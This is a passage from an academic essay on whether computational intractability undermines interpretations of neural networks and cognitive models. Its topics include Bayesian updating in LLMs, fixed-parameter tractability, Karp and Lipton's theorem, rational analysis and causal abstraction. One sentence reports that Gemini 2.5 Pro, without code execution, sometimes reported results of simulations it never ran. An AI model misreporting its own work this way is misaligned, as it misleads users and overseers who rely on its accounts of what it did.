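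The evidence on large language models is less favourable. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its current prediction equals the average of its next predictions, weighted by how probable it considers each outcome. In the coin example, the prediction of 0.76 would rise to 0.79 after a one and fall to 0.68 after a zero, and the weighted average is again 0.76. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, and the models violated it even on simple synthetic data, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with many moves, updating was approximately Bayesian but deteriorated as the interaction went on.

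A defender can still call these models approximately Bayesian, but without further detail that claim would be compatible with any of these results. It becomes informative once the defender specifies how large the deviations are, for which prompts and over what length.

Whether the model may write out its reasoning also matters. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the full statistical description of eight invented protein classes and asked them to update their probabilities after each of up to six experiments. Five models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true class, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Three of the five have a reasoning mode, and with it they came close to the exact answers. A Bayesian interpretation would therefore be accurate for the written reasoning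 here but wrong for the immediate answers.

In a harder version, the exact answer required an integral with no closed formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this without prompting, but without code execution it sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run. When it could execute code, it wrote a program that estimated the integral by random sampling, and it matched the ideal Bayesian. In that case the heuristic is a readable program, and a correct account of how the system gets its answers has to describe it.

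## Small parameters, fixed size and work done in training

Someone can also defend an intractable interpretation without claiming that the network approximates anything. A proof of NP-hardness covers inputs of every size and kind, but a particular network may receive only easy inputs, it may be too small for growth rates to matter, or training may have already done the hard computation.

### When the hard part stays small

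Suppose a network reads a list of friendships and a number $k$, and outputs 1 if $k$ of the people are all friends with each other. A researcher concludes that the network solves the clique problem. A colleague points out that the problem is NP-hard, and the researcher replies that in practice $k$ is never more than ten.

This reply doesn't help much, because even small cliques are hard to find. For 10,000 people and $k = 10$, a method that takes $n^k$ steps needs $10^{40}$ steps, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years at a billion steps per second. But the number of friends each person has might be small too. If nobody has more than ten friends, every clique consists of one person and some of that person's friends. Ten friends have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, so there are only about ten million candidate groups, and the same computer can check them all in about a second. The number of candidates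 is at most $2^d \cdot n$, where $d$ is the largest number of friends anyone has, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for $d$.

The researcher can therefore keep the restricted interpretation that the network finds cliques in groups where nobody has more than ten friends. The FPT-Cognition thesis allows the same kind of repair for theories of the mind. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) describe a procedure for it in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. The theorist checks whether the proposed function is intractable. If it is, the theorist puts plausible bounds on some parameters and checks whether that makes it tractable. If no plausible bounds do, the theorist changes the function itself. Van Rooij and colleagues compare this to explaining how birds fly. A bird flies well in normal winds but fails in a sufficiently violent storm,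 so the explanation has to mention the range of winds as well as the wings.

A forward pass limits how many steps can happen one after another, as well as the total number of steps. A network could check all the candidate cliques in parallel, since no check depends on another. The earlier method for finding ten people who cover every friendship branches into 1,024 lines of attempts. A network could also follow these in parallel, but each line consists of ten successive picks, which fit into 32 layers only if each pick takes at most three layers. For a cover of 20 people, each pick would have to fit into a single layer. Yet the whole search for such a cover among 10,000 people takes only about ten billion steps, fewer than a model with 70 billion weights performs for one token. So a proof of fixed-parameter tractability may not be enough, because the parameter also has to limit the number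 of steps that must happen one after another.

How fast the running time grows with the parameter also matters. Besold and Robere accept even a factor of $2^{O(k)}$ when $k$ is guaranteed to be small, but the $O$ allows any constant multiple of $k$ in the exponent. For 10,000 items and a parameter of 10, an algorithm with a factor of $2^{k}$ takes about ten million steps, or a hundredth of a second, while one with a factor of $2^{5k}$ takes more than 300 years.

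The researcher has to check empirically that the parameter is small. In the clique example, he should count each person's friends in the lists that the network receives. He can also adapt the test that van Rooij proposed for people, and raise the parameter by writing lists in which the group stays the same size but the most popular people have 15, 20 or 30 friends. If the network examines subsets of friends, its accuracy should fall as this number rises and depend much less on the size of the group. If accuracy falls with group size instead, he has chosen the wrong parameter. If it doesn't fall at all, the network uses some other method. The test is much easier to run on a network than on people, who get tired and remember earlier trials.

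However, "normal conditions" are harder to define for an AI model than for a bird. A bird can wait out a storm, but a public chatbot receives whatever its users type, and some of them try to make it fail. Vilas and colleagues note that users phrase prompts in more varied ways than experimenters do, and they want mechanistic explanations to cover this ordinary use too. An interpretation restricted to a certain range of inputs makes no predictions outside that range.

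### Easy on average

A problem can also be easy on typical inputs when no parameter is small. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among the 10,000 people are friends. Everyone then has about 5,000 friends, so the restriction to ten friends doesn't help. But such a group contains, on average, about $8 \times 10^{19}$ cliques of ten. A network that always output 1 would be right on practically every such random list when asked whether it contains a clique of ten.

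Now suppose the 10,000 people belong to nine teams, and each person is friends with everyone outside their own team and no one on it. Almost 89% of all pairs are friends, compared with 50% in the random groups. Still, no ten people are all friends, because among any ten at least two belong to the same team. The network that always outputs 1 gets this group wrong, and so does one that bases its output on the number of friendships.

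So a network can be right on nearly all random lists without looking for cliques, even though the problem is NP-hard. To show that the network does look for cliques, the researcher needs inputs on which cruder methods fail, such as the nine teams.

Some problems are believed to be hard even on typical inputs. RSA encryption relies on factoring being infeasible for typical products of two large random primes, not just for a few specially chosen ones. A claim that a network factors such products in a single pass, with only rare errors, would conflict with this assumption. It wouldn't conflict with P ≠ NP, which is compatible with every problem in NP being easy on average.

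### One network with a bounded context

A more radical objection is that complexity classes do not apply to individual networks. These classes describe how running time grows with input length, but a trained network has a fixed size and a maximum input length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 256,000 tokens has $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ possible full-length inputs. Because that number is finite, a table could in principle list the right answer to each of them.

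Strictly speaking, the objection is correct. NP-hardness alone never rules out that one particular network solves a problem on every input that fits into its context. But the network can't do so with a lookup table of all its inputs. At 16 bits per weight, 70 billion weights hold about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits, which is just enough to store yes-or-no answers for all 40-bit inputs. A table for 60-bit inputs would need about a million times as many bits. So the network has to use some procedure that exploits regularities in the problem, and the researcher still has to explain that procedure.

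For a single network, the researcher can also count operations instead of using complexity classes, so the result doesn't depend on whether the problem is NP-hard or whether P equals NP. Suppose that, under some interpretation, the network examines every subset of the items in a list. With 20 items there are about a million subsets, and the model's 70 billion multiplications per token may be enough to examine them all. With 60 items there are more than $10^{18}$ subsets, which is too many, so the interpretation is false.

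However, counting rules out only the proposed procedure. Another researcher could claim that the network solves the 60-item problem exactly by a quicker method that nobody has described. No theorem about growth rules this out at a fixed size, but the claim would need some evidence, as it would for the brain.

The best reply to the finite-size objection is that researchers usually want an interpretation to do more than describe one network. Vilas and colleagues observe that researchers look for mechanisms that stay the same across kinds of input and random starting weights, and as models get larger. An account of factual recall, for instance, should cover both geography and literature. Researchers often don't say whether their claims cover GPT-3, all transformers or something in between. A claim about how models of every size solve a problem on ever longer inputs is a claim about growth, so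 hardness results apply to it.

Szymanik and Verbrugge argue that any ceiling on input size would be arbitrary. This argument is weaker for a network than for a mind, because developers set the network's ceiling themselves and publish it. A better question is how far the interpretation is supposed to extend. If the researcher claims to explain only this network, on inputs of up to 20 items, a hardness proof is irrelevant. But the interpretation then gives no reason to expect anything about 21 items or about next year's model.

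### When a lookup table is the right explanation

Networks sometimes look up their answers, as in factual recall. A model cannot derive "Paris" from the words "France" and "capital". Such facts follow no general rule that an explanation could state instead, so an account in terms of stored pairs leaves nothing out.

Multiplication is less clear-cut because the answers follow a rule. A model that gives the right product for all numbers up to 12 may have stored 144 answers or may calculate them. If it has stored them, it should do badly on products it has not seen, and erasing the entry for 7 × 8 should spoil that answer without affecting 7 × 9. A large model could store the products of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but not those of the about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model that reliably multiplies random ten-digit numbers must therefore calculate, although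 it may look up the products of single digits along the way.

A lookup table is the right explanation if the cases are few enough to fit into the weights and the network treats each of them separately. But it explains only those cases, and someone who attributes a general capacity to the network also has to explain how it handles new ones. Van Rooij and colleagues make this point about people, who can understand an unlimited number of new sentences and so cannot have acquired an answer to each one through evolution or in childhood.

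### Hard work done in advance

Training uses far more computation than a forward pass, so perhaps it solves the hard part of a problem once and stores the result in the weights. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford similarly proposed that evolution or a long process of learning may build in behaviour that would take people too much computation to work out on the spot. Van Rooij and colleagues find two ideas in this proposal. The first is that evolution may have settled which function a creature should compute. That is plausible, but the creature still has to compute the function for every new input, which is the intractable part. The second is that evolution may have prepared the answer for each input. That would avoid the intractable computation, but it amounts to a lookup table.

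How much can be worked out during training depends on how much of the problem stays the same. Suppose a model plans round trips on a fixed map of 50 cities. If users always want to visit all 50, training needs to store only one route, and it doesn't matter how long that route took to find. If users choose which cities to visit, there are about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ possible lists. A model with 70 billion weights has about a thousandth of a bit of storage per list, which is too little to store a separate route for each.

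The large amount of computation used in training also allows only a small increase in problem size when the work grows exponentially. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, so a training run on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much as running the network on 45 trillion. If each extra item doubles the work, 45 trillion times as much computation is enough for only about 45 more items.

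Stored information can be far more useful than a list of answers found by exhaustive search. One fast test for prime numbers does some arithmetic with a chosen number called a base. Prime numbers always pass, but some composite numbers also pass with certain bases. Long calculations, which had to be done only once, have shown that no composite number below about $3 \times 10^{23}$ passes with all twelve primes up to 37 as bases. A program that stores those twelve primes can therefore classify every number in this range quickly and without error.

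### Karp and Lipton's theorem

Complexity theorists study this kind of help under the name of non-uniform computation. A program receives its input together with a string of "advice" that can depend only on the input's length, so all inputs of 1,000 bits come with the same advice. The program's running time doesn't include the work of producing the advice, and there may be no algorithm that can produce it. The class P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Equivalently, these are the problems that can be solved with a separate logic circuit for each input length, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with that length.

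The definition fits trained networks well if the weights are treated as the advice. If a series of networks has one network for each input length, and the number of weights grows polynomially with that length, then everything the networks can compute with numbers of reasonable precision is in P/poly. This holds however long or clever their training is, and whether they answer in one pass or write out a polynomial number of steps first.

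In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if P/poly contains an NP-hard problem, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Each level of this hierarchy allows one more alternation between "some" and "every". NP contains questions like "Is there a good move?", where a computer can quickly check whether a given move is good. The next level includes questions such as "Is there a move that is good against every reply?" and, with the order reversed, "Does every opening have a good reply?"

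If short advice made NP-hard problems easy, there would be a short rulebook for quickly finding a good reply to any opening that has one. One could then replace the question of whether every opening has a good reply with the question of whether some short rulebook gives a good reply to every opening. This changes "every, then some" into "some, then every". Repeating this step would reduce any number of alternations to two, so all the higher levels would coincide with the second.

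If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no amount of training can produce a series of polynomial-size networks that solves an NP-hard problem on every input. This is the strongest answer to the appeal to training because it doesn't depend on how training works. But it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since the hierarchy might collapse to its second level even if P and NP differ. It also doesn't apply if the networks grow exponentially, if they are wrong on rare inputs, or if the claim concerns only one network of one size.

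The proof that VP ≠ VNP supports the idea that preparation can't remove every kind of hardness, because it also applies to non-uniform computation. As Aaronson explains, no series of circuits made of additions, multiplications and constants can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, with a polynomial number of gates (except possibly in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0). The circuit for each matrix size may contain any constants, so in this setting no choice of stored numbers can reduce the number of gates to a polynomial. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, which can also compare numbers and set negative ones to zero.

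### Evolution and gradient descent

Karp and Lipton's theorem concerns what weights could do if finding them took no computation. It leaves open whether training could find them. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) raise the corresponding question about evolution in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*.

Rich and colleagues examine three theories that avoid intractable thinking by assuming that the mind is fast by design. The first is resource-rational analysis. In the second, people have a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and in the third, a large collection of specialised modules. In each case evolution has to find the design, a task that Rich and colleagues define mathematically. The input lists the situations a creature can face, how it perceives them, the actions available and how good each action is in each situation. It also specifies a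 class of possible minds. The task is to find a mind in that class whose actions reach a required average quality while using an acceptable amount of resources.

This task is NP-hard for all three theories. The proof translates a known hard problem into it, that of choosing triples from a collection so that every element appears in exactly one chosen triple. Lowering the required quality does not help in general, because the definition allows any threshold above zero. By contrast, a mind that considers every option and picks the best is easy to evolve, because one short program describes it, but it is intractable to use. Rich and colleagues use these results to argue that the appeal to evolution only moves the intractability. They also answer the objection that evolution is a random process with no goal, arguing that randomised search is subject to the same limits as other tractable computation.

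Their definition almost describes the training of a neural network. The situations become training examples, the quality of an action becomes the score that training is meant to improve, and the class of minds becomes the network's architecture. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a matching hardness result: it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of only three threshold units can fit a given set of examples.

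Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This is a more directed search than mutation and selection, and Vilas and colleagues warn against applying ideas about evolution to artificial systems too easily. But the general argument applies to training as well as evolution. Suppose that gradient descent, in polynomial time and from examples that a computer can generate quickly, always produced weights that solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Training the network and then running it would together be a fast randomised method for that problem. If no such method exists, training can't reliably produce such weights.

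Training data can complicate this argument because they do not have to come from a fast computation. Internet text records centuries of human work, including proofs and measurements that took years to obtain, so a model may receive answers that neither it nor its training procedure could have worked out. Karp and Lipton's theorem still applies because it allows advice from any source.

The parallel is weaker when the claim concerns one particular network. The hardness proof of Rich and colleagues covers every possible environment, whereas a developer trains a model on one set of data and can then measure how well it does. If the model scores well on new examples, the developer can conclude that training found good weights for such examples, even without a theory of training. Fitting a set of examples is hard for a network of three units, but a network with enough units can fit any consistent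 set by memorising it. To exclude minds of this kind, Rich and colleagues limited the number of modules so that each has to deal with more than a handful of situations. For large networks, the hard part is finding weights that also work on new inputs.

Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution did only part of the work and that the world is "friendly", in that it mostly presents problems that creatures can solve. Training data may be friendly to networks in the same way. Researchers can study this more easily in networks than in species, because they can generate the training data, make the problems gradually harder, and see at what point gradient descent stops finding a general solution.

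## The difference between an explanation and the thing it explains

A theory can be hard to calculate with even when the thing it explains happens easily. Simulating the air around a flapping wing takes a great deal of computation, but a sparrow flies without doing that computation. Someone defending an intractable interpretation of a network can similarly argue that the function in the interpretation is the researcher's tool, and that the network doesn't have to evaluate it. On this view, if the function takes centuries to evaluate, that is a difficulty only for the researcher.

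According to this defence, the network does not have to handle the hard function at all, whereas the defences based on approximation, small parameters and training assume that it does in some way. If this defence is right, a proof of NP-hardness never counts against an interpretation, and there is no basis for requiring the attributed computation to be tractable.

### Describing behaviour without attributing the calculation

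The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford developed this defence for rational analysis, a method that John Anderson proposed in 1990. The theorist specifies a cognitive system's goals, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, works out which behaviour would be optimal, and compares that with what people do.

The Wason selection task shows how such an explanation works. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Logically, the right cards are the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose those two, and most choose the vowel and the even number. Oaksford and Chater suggested that people are trying to learn as much as possible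 about whether the letters and numbers are connected, and that they assume vowels and even numbers are rare, like the things that most everyday rules are about. Finding a vowel behind an even number would then be unlikely unless the two were connected, so the even number is worth turning over. According to Reijula's *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, the model fits the experimental data very well. It involves probabilities and logarithms, but accepting it doesn't require believing that the participants did these calculations.

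Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, admit that calculating the optimal behaviour for complex problems is typically intractable. They see no contradiction, because the optimal function is "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment". They make the comparison with birds, which they take from Marr.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, call this rational description, as opposed to rational calculation. A theorist who offers a rational description claims only that behaviour approximately matches what a calculation would recommend. Chater and colleagues write that, given this distinction, "these concerns about computational complexity disappear", and they make the step about computational limits optional. They point out that economists already work this way. Many nineteenth-century economists thought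 of utility as something in people's minds, but their successors redefined it as a summary of people's choices. An economist can therefore describe a shopper as maximising utility without supposing that the shopper calculates anything.

The same paper discusses a shortcut from Gigerenzer's group for guessing which of two German cities is larger. A person who recognises only one of the names picks that city. Otherwise the person compares the cities on features such as having a football team or being a state capital, starting with the most informative, and decides by the first one on which they differ. The shortcut ignores most of the available information, but it did as well as linear regression when Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it. Chater and colleagues argue that its success still needs explaining, and that the explanation requires probability theory even though using the shortcut does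 not.

### Five readings of "as if"

Van Rooij and colleagues ask what it means to say that people behave "as if" they calculated an intractable function $f$. They find five possible meanings in the writings of Chater, Oaksford and others, and argue that none makes an intractable $f$ acceptable.

The bird analogy suggests that people might produce the values of $f$ without computing at all. Some scientists have claimed that physical systems solve NP-hard problems this way, for example that a soap film stretched between pegs finds the shortest network of lines connecting them. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such claims have never held up. (A soap film settles into an arrangement that no small change would shorten, which need not be the shortest overall.) They also doubt that Chater and Oaksford intend this reading, since the two write that people have to use successful algorithms.

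People might instead compute $f$ unconsciously, by a process unlike a statistician's calculation. Psychologists have proposed such processes, including activation spreading through a neural network, and have supported them with theorems that they would converge on $f$ given unlimited resources. But NP-hardness applies to every procedure for computing $f$, conscious or not. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that when one of these processes runs fast and performs well in a simulation, the simulation covers only inputs for which $f$ is easy to compute.

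Evolution or learning might also have done the computation beforehand, but this avoids the problem only if the answer to every input is ready in advance. Chater and Oaksford concede that flexible behaviour can require computation on the spot, and give the example of how people organise what they see. According to the two leading theories, the visual system looks for either the simplest or the most likely interpretation of an image. Both searches are intractable, and Chater and Oaksford accept that the visual system can only approximate them.

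That leaves heuristics and approximation. Appealing to a heuristic creates the inconsistency described earlier, because $f$ and the heuristic yield different predictions for some inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues let a theorist use $f$ provisionally while nobody knows which function the heuristic computes, but they insist that someone must eventually identify that function. They define approximation as a method with a limit on how far its output can deviate from $f$. They accept that such methods exist for some intractable functions but regard those functions as exceptions, so they expect anyone who relies on approximation to show that it is feasible for the function in question.

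The reading they accept restricts $f$, as described earlier, to the inputs that people meet under normal conditions. If the restricted function is tractable, people who compute it behave as if they computed $f$, because the two functions give the same outputs on those inputs. For example, a traveller whose cities all lie on a circle seems to have solved the general problem until he gets a map where they don't.

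### How much of the defence survives

The argument about unconscious computation is the strongest part of this case, and it applies fully to networks. A network can behave as if it followed a statistician's procedure, giving the same outputs without going through the same steps, just as the two small networks described at the start compute exclusive-or by different steps. But a network that gives the value of $f$ for every input does compute $f$, because computing a function means reliably producing its outputs. So behaving exactly as if it computed $f$ cannot take less computation than computing $f$.

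The comparison with birds also fails here. The equations of aerodynamics describe how air moves around a wing. The counterpart for a network would be the equations for its units, which are easy to evaluate because every forward pass evaluates them. An intractable $f$ instead specifies the network's outputs. Saying that a network computes such an $f$ would be more like saying that a sparrow can report the airflow around any wing in any wind, which would be doubtful if calculating that airflow were intractable.

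A defender has a better answer, which is to give $f$ another role. Suppose that evolution or learning favoured a certain heuristic because its results tend to be nearly as good as those of $f$. Then $f$ is the standard that explains why people have this heuristic, while the heuristic alone determines what they do. The theorist makes one prediction for each input, so the inconsistency disappears, and nobody has to perform an intractable computation at the moment of acting. (The search for the heuristic may be intractable, as Rich and colleagues argued about evolution, but that is a separate difficulty.)

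*Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, by Chater and Oaksford, distinguishes mechanistic explanations, which analyse the internal causes of a phenomenon, from purposive ones, which state what problem it solves. A purposive explanation of the heart, for example, is that its function is to pump blood. In their 2000 paper, Chater and Oaksford accept that a full explanation of behaviour requires an account of the algorithms. Where a goal is intractable, they suggest looking for a more limited goal that serves it. A chess player cannot work out how to maximise the chance of winning, for example, but may be able to work out how to control the middle of the board. This is close to the revision that van Rooij and colleagues recommend.

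However, a purposive explanation needs evidence of its own. Van Rooij and colleagues note that the theorist has to show both that $f$ is optimal and that people behave as they do *because* it is optimal. Reijula objects that natural selection requires only an advantage over the local competition, and that theorists often choose the goals and the features of the environment by intuition. Reijula argues that without the assumption that people behave optimally, a rational analysis describes the best behaviour in a given situation. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't explain what people do.

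So the defence works for explanations of why a system behaves as it does, if the evidence exists, but not for mechanistic explanations, which by definition describe how the parts produce the behaviour.

### Four claims about one network

Researchers can easily confuse the two kinds of explanation when they say that a network "does" something. Suppose developers train a network to read a list of stops on a flat map and output, in a single pass, the length of the shortest round trip. The problem is NP-hard in general, so they limit their training examples to 12 stops, few enough for a computer to find the shortest round trip by checking them all (about 20 million for 12 stops). Researchers might then make any of the following claims, where $f$ is the length of the shortest round trip.

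| Claim | How to check it | Does NP-hardness count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers trained the network towards $f$. | Read the training code and data. | No |
| The network's outputs resemble $f$. | Compare them with $f$ on a stated set of inputs. | Only if the claim includes a guarantee that is itself hard to meet |
| The network computes $f$. | Look for an input on which its output differs from $f$. | Yes, if the claim covers lists of every length |
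| The network computes $f$ by procedure A. | Measure and alter its internal values. | Yes, and A may be too slow even if $f$ is tractable |

The claim about training holds because the developers need correct answers only for the examples they train on. They could even train a network towards a function that no algorithm can compute, if they had somehow obtained some of its values.

A claim of resemblance is nearly as safe, since no theorem rules out outputs that are 3% too high on average for new lists of 12 stops. Even a guarantee can be feasible. For stops on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can stay within any fixed percentage of the shortest route, but if the distances between stops could be arbitrary, staying within any constant factor would be NP-hard.

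But people tend to overstate resemblance. Levy's *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* discusses a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. The model's designers assume that people run a rough mental simulation once or a few times. Physicists also use repeated random simulation, but they can get as close to the right probability as they like by running it a great many times. Three runs can only yield a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In one experiment, people tended to rate a collapse with the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones as more probable than a collapse of any kind. Levy concludes that an algorithm may count as an approximation in physics even if the people who use it get nowhere near the Bayesian answer. Similarly, a network's use of sampling or averaging would not show that its outputs are close to $f$, and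 researchers would have to measure how close they are.

A hardness proof is designed to refute the claim that the network computes $f$ on lists of every length, which is false unless $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals NP. The claim that the network computes $f$ by comparing all possible round trips can be refuted without any conjecture, for as few as 20 stops. There are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ round trips of 20 stops, far more than a model with 70 billion weights can compare in one pass. A procedure can also be too slow when the function is easy to compute, as with tracking 1,000 moves of the cups one at a time.

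According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the claim that a network implements an algorithm is true if one can translate between the two in a way that preserves what causes what. But such a claim can be true without explaining very much. For one precisely specified behaviour of a single network, a translation like this is about as much as anyone could ask for. Usually, though, researchers propose an algorithm that is supposed to handle every instance of a task, so they also need to know whether the translation holds beyond the inputs they tried. Hardness results bear only on this more general claim.

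### Explaining a model by the problem it was trained to solve

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanations on what a model is trained to do. Psychologists have to guess which goals evolution gave the mind, but developers write a model's training objective. For large language models, the main objective is to predict the next token of a text.

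R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues predicted from this objective that language models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. Suppose a model is counting the letters in a list, and its evidence favours 29 over 30 by two to one. If 30 is five times as common in text as 29, a good predictor should still favour 30 by five to two. When the researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. With a simple cipher, it correctly decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words.

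This explanation doesn't require perfect prediction to be tractable, and it almost certainly isn't. Imagine a web page that prints a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The page's author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it would have to factor the number to predict the primes. Developers can still train a model on this page, but it will do badly on those digits. The training objective doesn't imply that the model can factor large numbers.

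Ku and colleagues say that a Bayesian model can be useful for understanding a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. The differences between the model and the system show what is left to explain at other levels. For example, the probabilities that GPT-4 gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they deviate from this systematically. The training objective alone doesn't explain which parts of GPT-4 cause the deviation, or why the accuracy for 29 was 17% and not 50%. It also doesn't fully explain newer models, which developers train further to follow instructions and reason step by step.

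Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, leaves open whether language models make formal theories of rationality unnecessary in cognitive science or whether researchers still need them to explain the models. The counting result supports the view that they are still needed, because a Bayesian analysis led researchers to find an error that few people would have expected a machine to make.

Ku and colleagues place this kind of explanation at Marr's computational level, which they define as the problem a system has to solve and its ideal solution. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same term for the function the system actually computes. The tractability constraint applies to computational-level theories only in the second sense. An ideal solution can be intractable, provided nobody claims the system reaches it. Some of van Rooij's dispute with Chater and colleagues probably comes from this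 ambiguity, but not all of it, because Chater and colleagues also want the ideal solution to predict behaviour.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe a related ambiguity in claims about symbols and rules. Logic can characterise the right answers to a problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps by which someone reaches them. A system that reasons in accordance with logic may not apply rules of inference internally, since neural networks now show many of the abilities that researchers used to cite as evidence for such rules in people. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these networks approximate symbolic systems extremely well by other means, and that the symbolic system still helps to explain their behaviour because they learned from language, computer code and mathematics. If this is right, a proof that some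 form of logical reasoning is NP-hard would undermine the claim that the network draws every valid conclusion, but not the symbolic explanation of its behaviour.

The training objective is never enough to establish what a network computes, even when the objective is tractable. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained model would exactly satisfy its objective if it could represent any function, its training data matched the real distribution perfectly, and training found the best possible weights. None of these conditions holds in practice, so the model almost surely falls short. It may also have learned something else altogether, as when a network tells animals from furniture by the backgrounds of its training photographs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a model that learns to pursue a goal by planning can likewise learn a different goal from the training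 objective, since the two have to agree only on the training data.

### Easy to run, hard to explain

A network that runs quickly also need not have a manageable explanation, because explaining a network is a different task from running it. Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar distinction in rational analysis. Working out which function is optimal for a creature may be intractable, or even impossible for any algorithm, regardless of how hard it is for the creature to compute that function.

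One example is a network that checks a list of 43,000 3-SAT conditions on 10,000 variables. Its input is an assignment of true or false to each variable. It has one inner unit for each condition, which gives 1 if the assignment violates that condition and 0 otherwise. The output unit gives 1 exactly if all the inner units give 0. A pass takes about 170,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. A researcher might propose the simplest possible account of what the network computes, which is that it always outputs 0. This account is true exactly if no assignment satisfies all the conditions. There are $2^{10000}$ assignments, and for some lists of this size no known method could determine in a realistic time whether any of them does.

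Other networks have no short explanation. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs and builds a network that stores the results. A forward pass takes about 22 million multiplications, which again run in a fraction of a second. But short descriptions are far fewer than possible tables of coin tosses, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. A complete account of what such a network computes is therefore almost certain to be about a million bits long. Trained networks must be more regular than this if they give good answers to inputs they have never seen, but the speed of a forward pass doesn't indicate how much more.

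## How complex the translation between network and explanation may be

A researcher who claims that a network follows a certain procedure has to say which of the network's numbers stand for which of the procedure's variables. This translation can require a lot of computation. If nothing limits how much, the researcher can claim that a network follows almost any procedure, even an intractable one, by putting the hard computation in the translation.

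### Matching interventions

Many interpretability researchers use the theory of causal abstraction to test claims that a network carries out a particular procedure. They intervene on both the network and the procedure, then compare the effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

Suppose a researcher explains the six-unit network from the beginning as a procedure that computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. The researcher proposes translating between the two by counting OR as true when $h_1$ is at least 1, and AND as true when $h_2$ is at least 1. This translation gives the right values for all four inputs, but the network might not use $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the way the procedure uses OR and AND. To find out, the researcher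 runs the network on one input and replaces $h_2$ with the value it has for another. This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. The table lists every combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ it can produce.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | sum | network's output | OR | AND | procedure's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | false | false | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | false | true | 0 |
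| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | true | false | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | true | true | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | true | false | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | true | true | 0 |

Three of these combinations never occur in a normal run, and the network and the procedure agree on them too. The procedure is therefore a causal abstraction of the network.

In general, let $L$ be the network and $H$ the procedure. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The maps must satisfy

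$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the procedure. In a common version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates, the researcher divides the network's units into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for the units left over. Each variable then gets a function that reads its value off its block. If the match is imperfect, researchers report the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree.

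Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not match the obvious procedure to groups of units, but they succeeded after rotating a layer, which means replacing its units' values with certain weighted sums of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore let the researcher redescribe the network with a reversible function before dividing it into blocks. On their account, whether a network implements a procedure depends on which of these functions are allowed.

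### A waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers had already met this problem with physical systems. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost anything computes almost anything. Aaronson illustrates their argument with a waterfall in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state. Someone could label many of the initial states with chess positions and the final state that follows each one with a good move in that position, so that under these labels the waterfall plays chess. Searle concluded that such descriptions are too easy to produce to tell us anything about minds.

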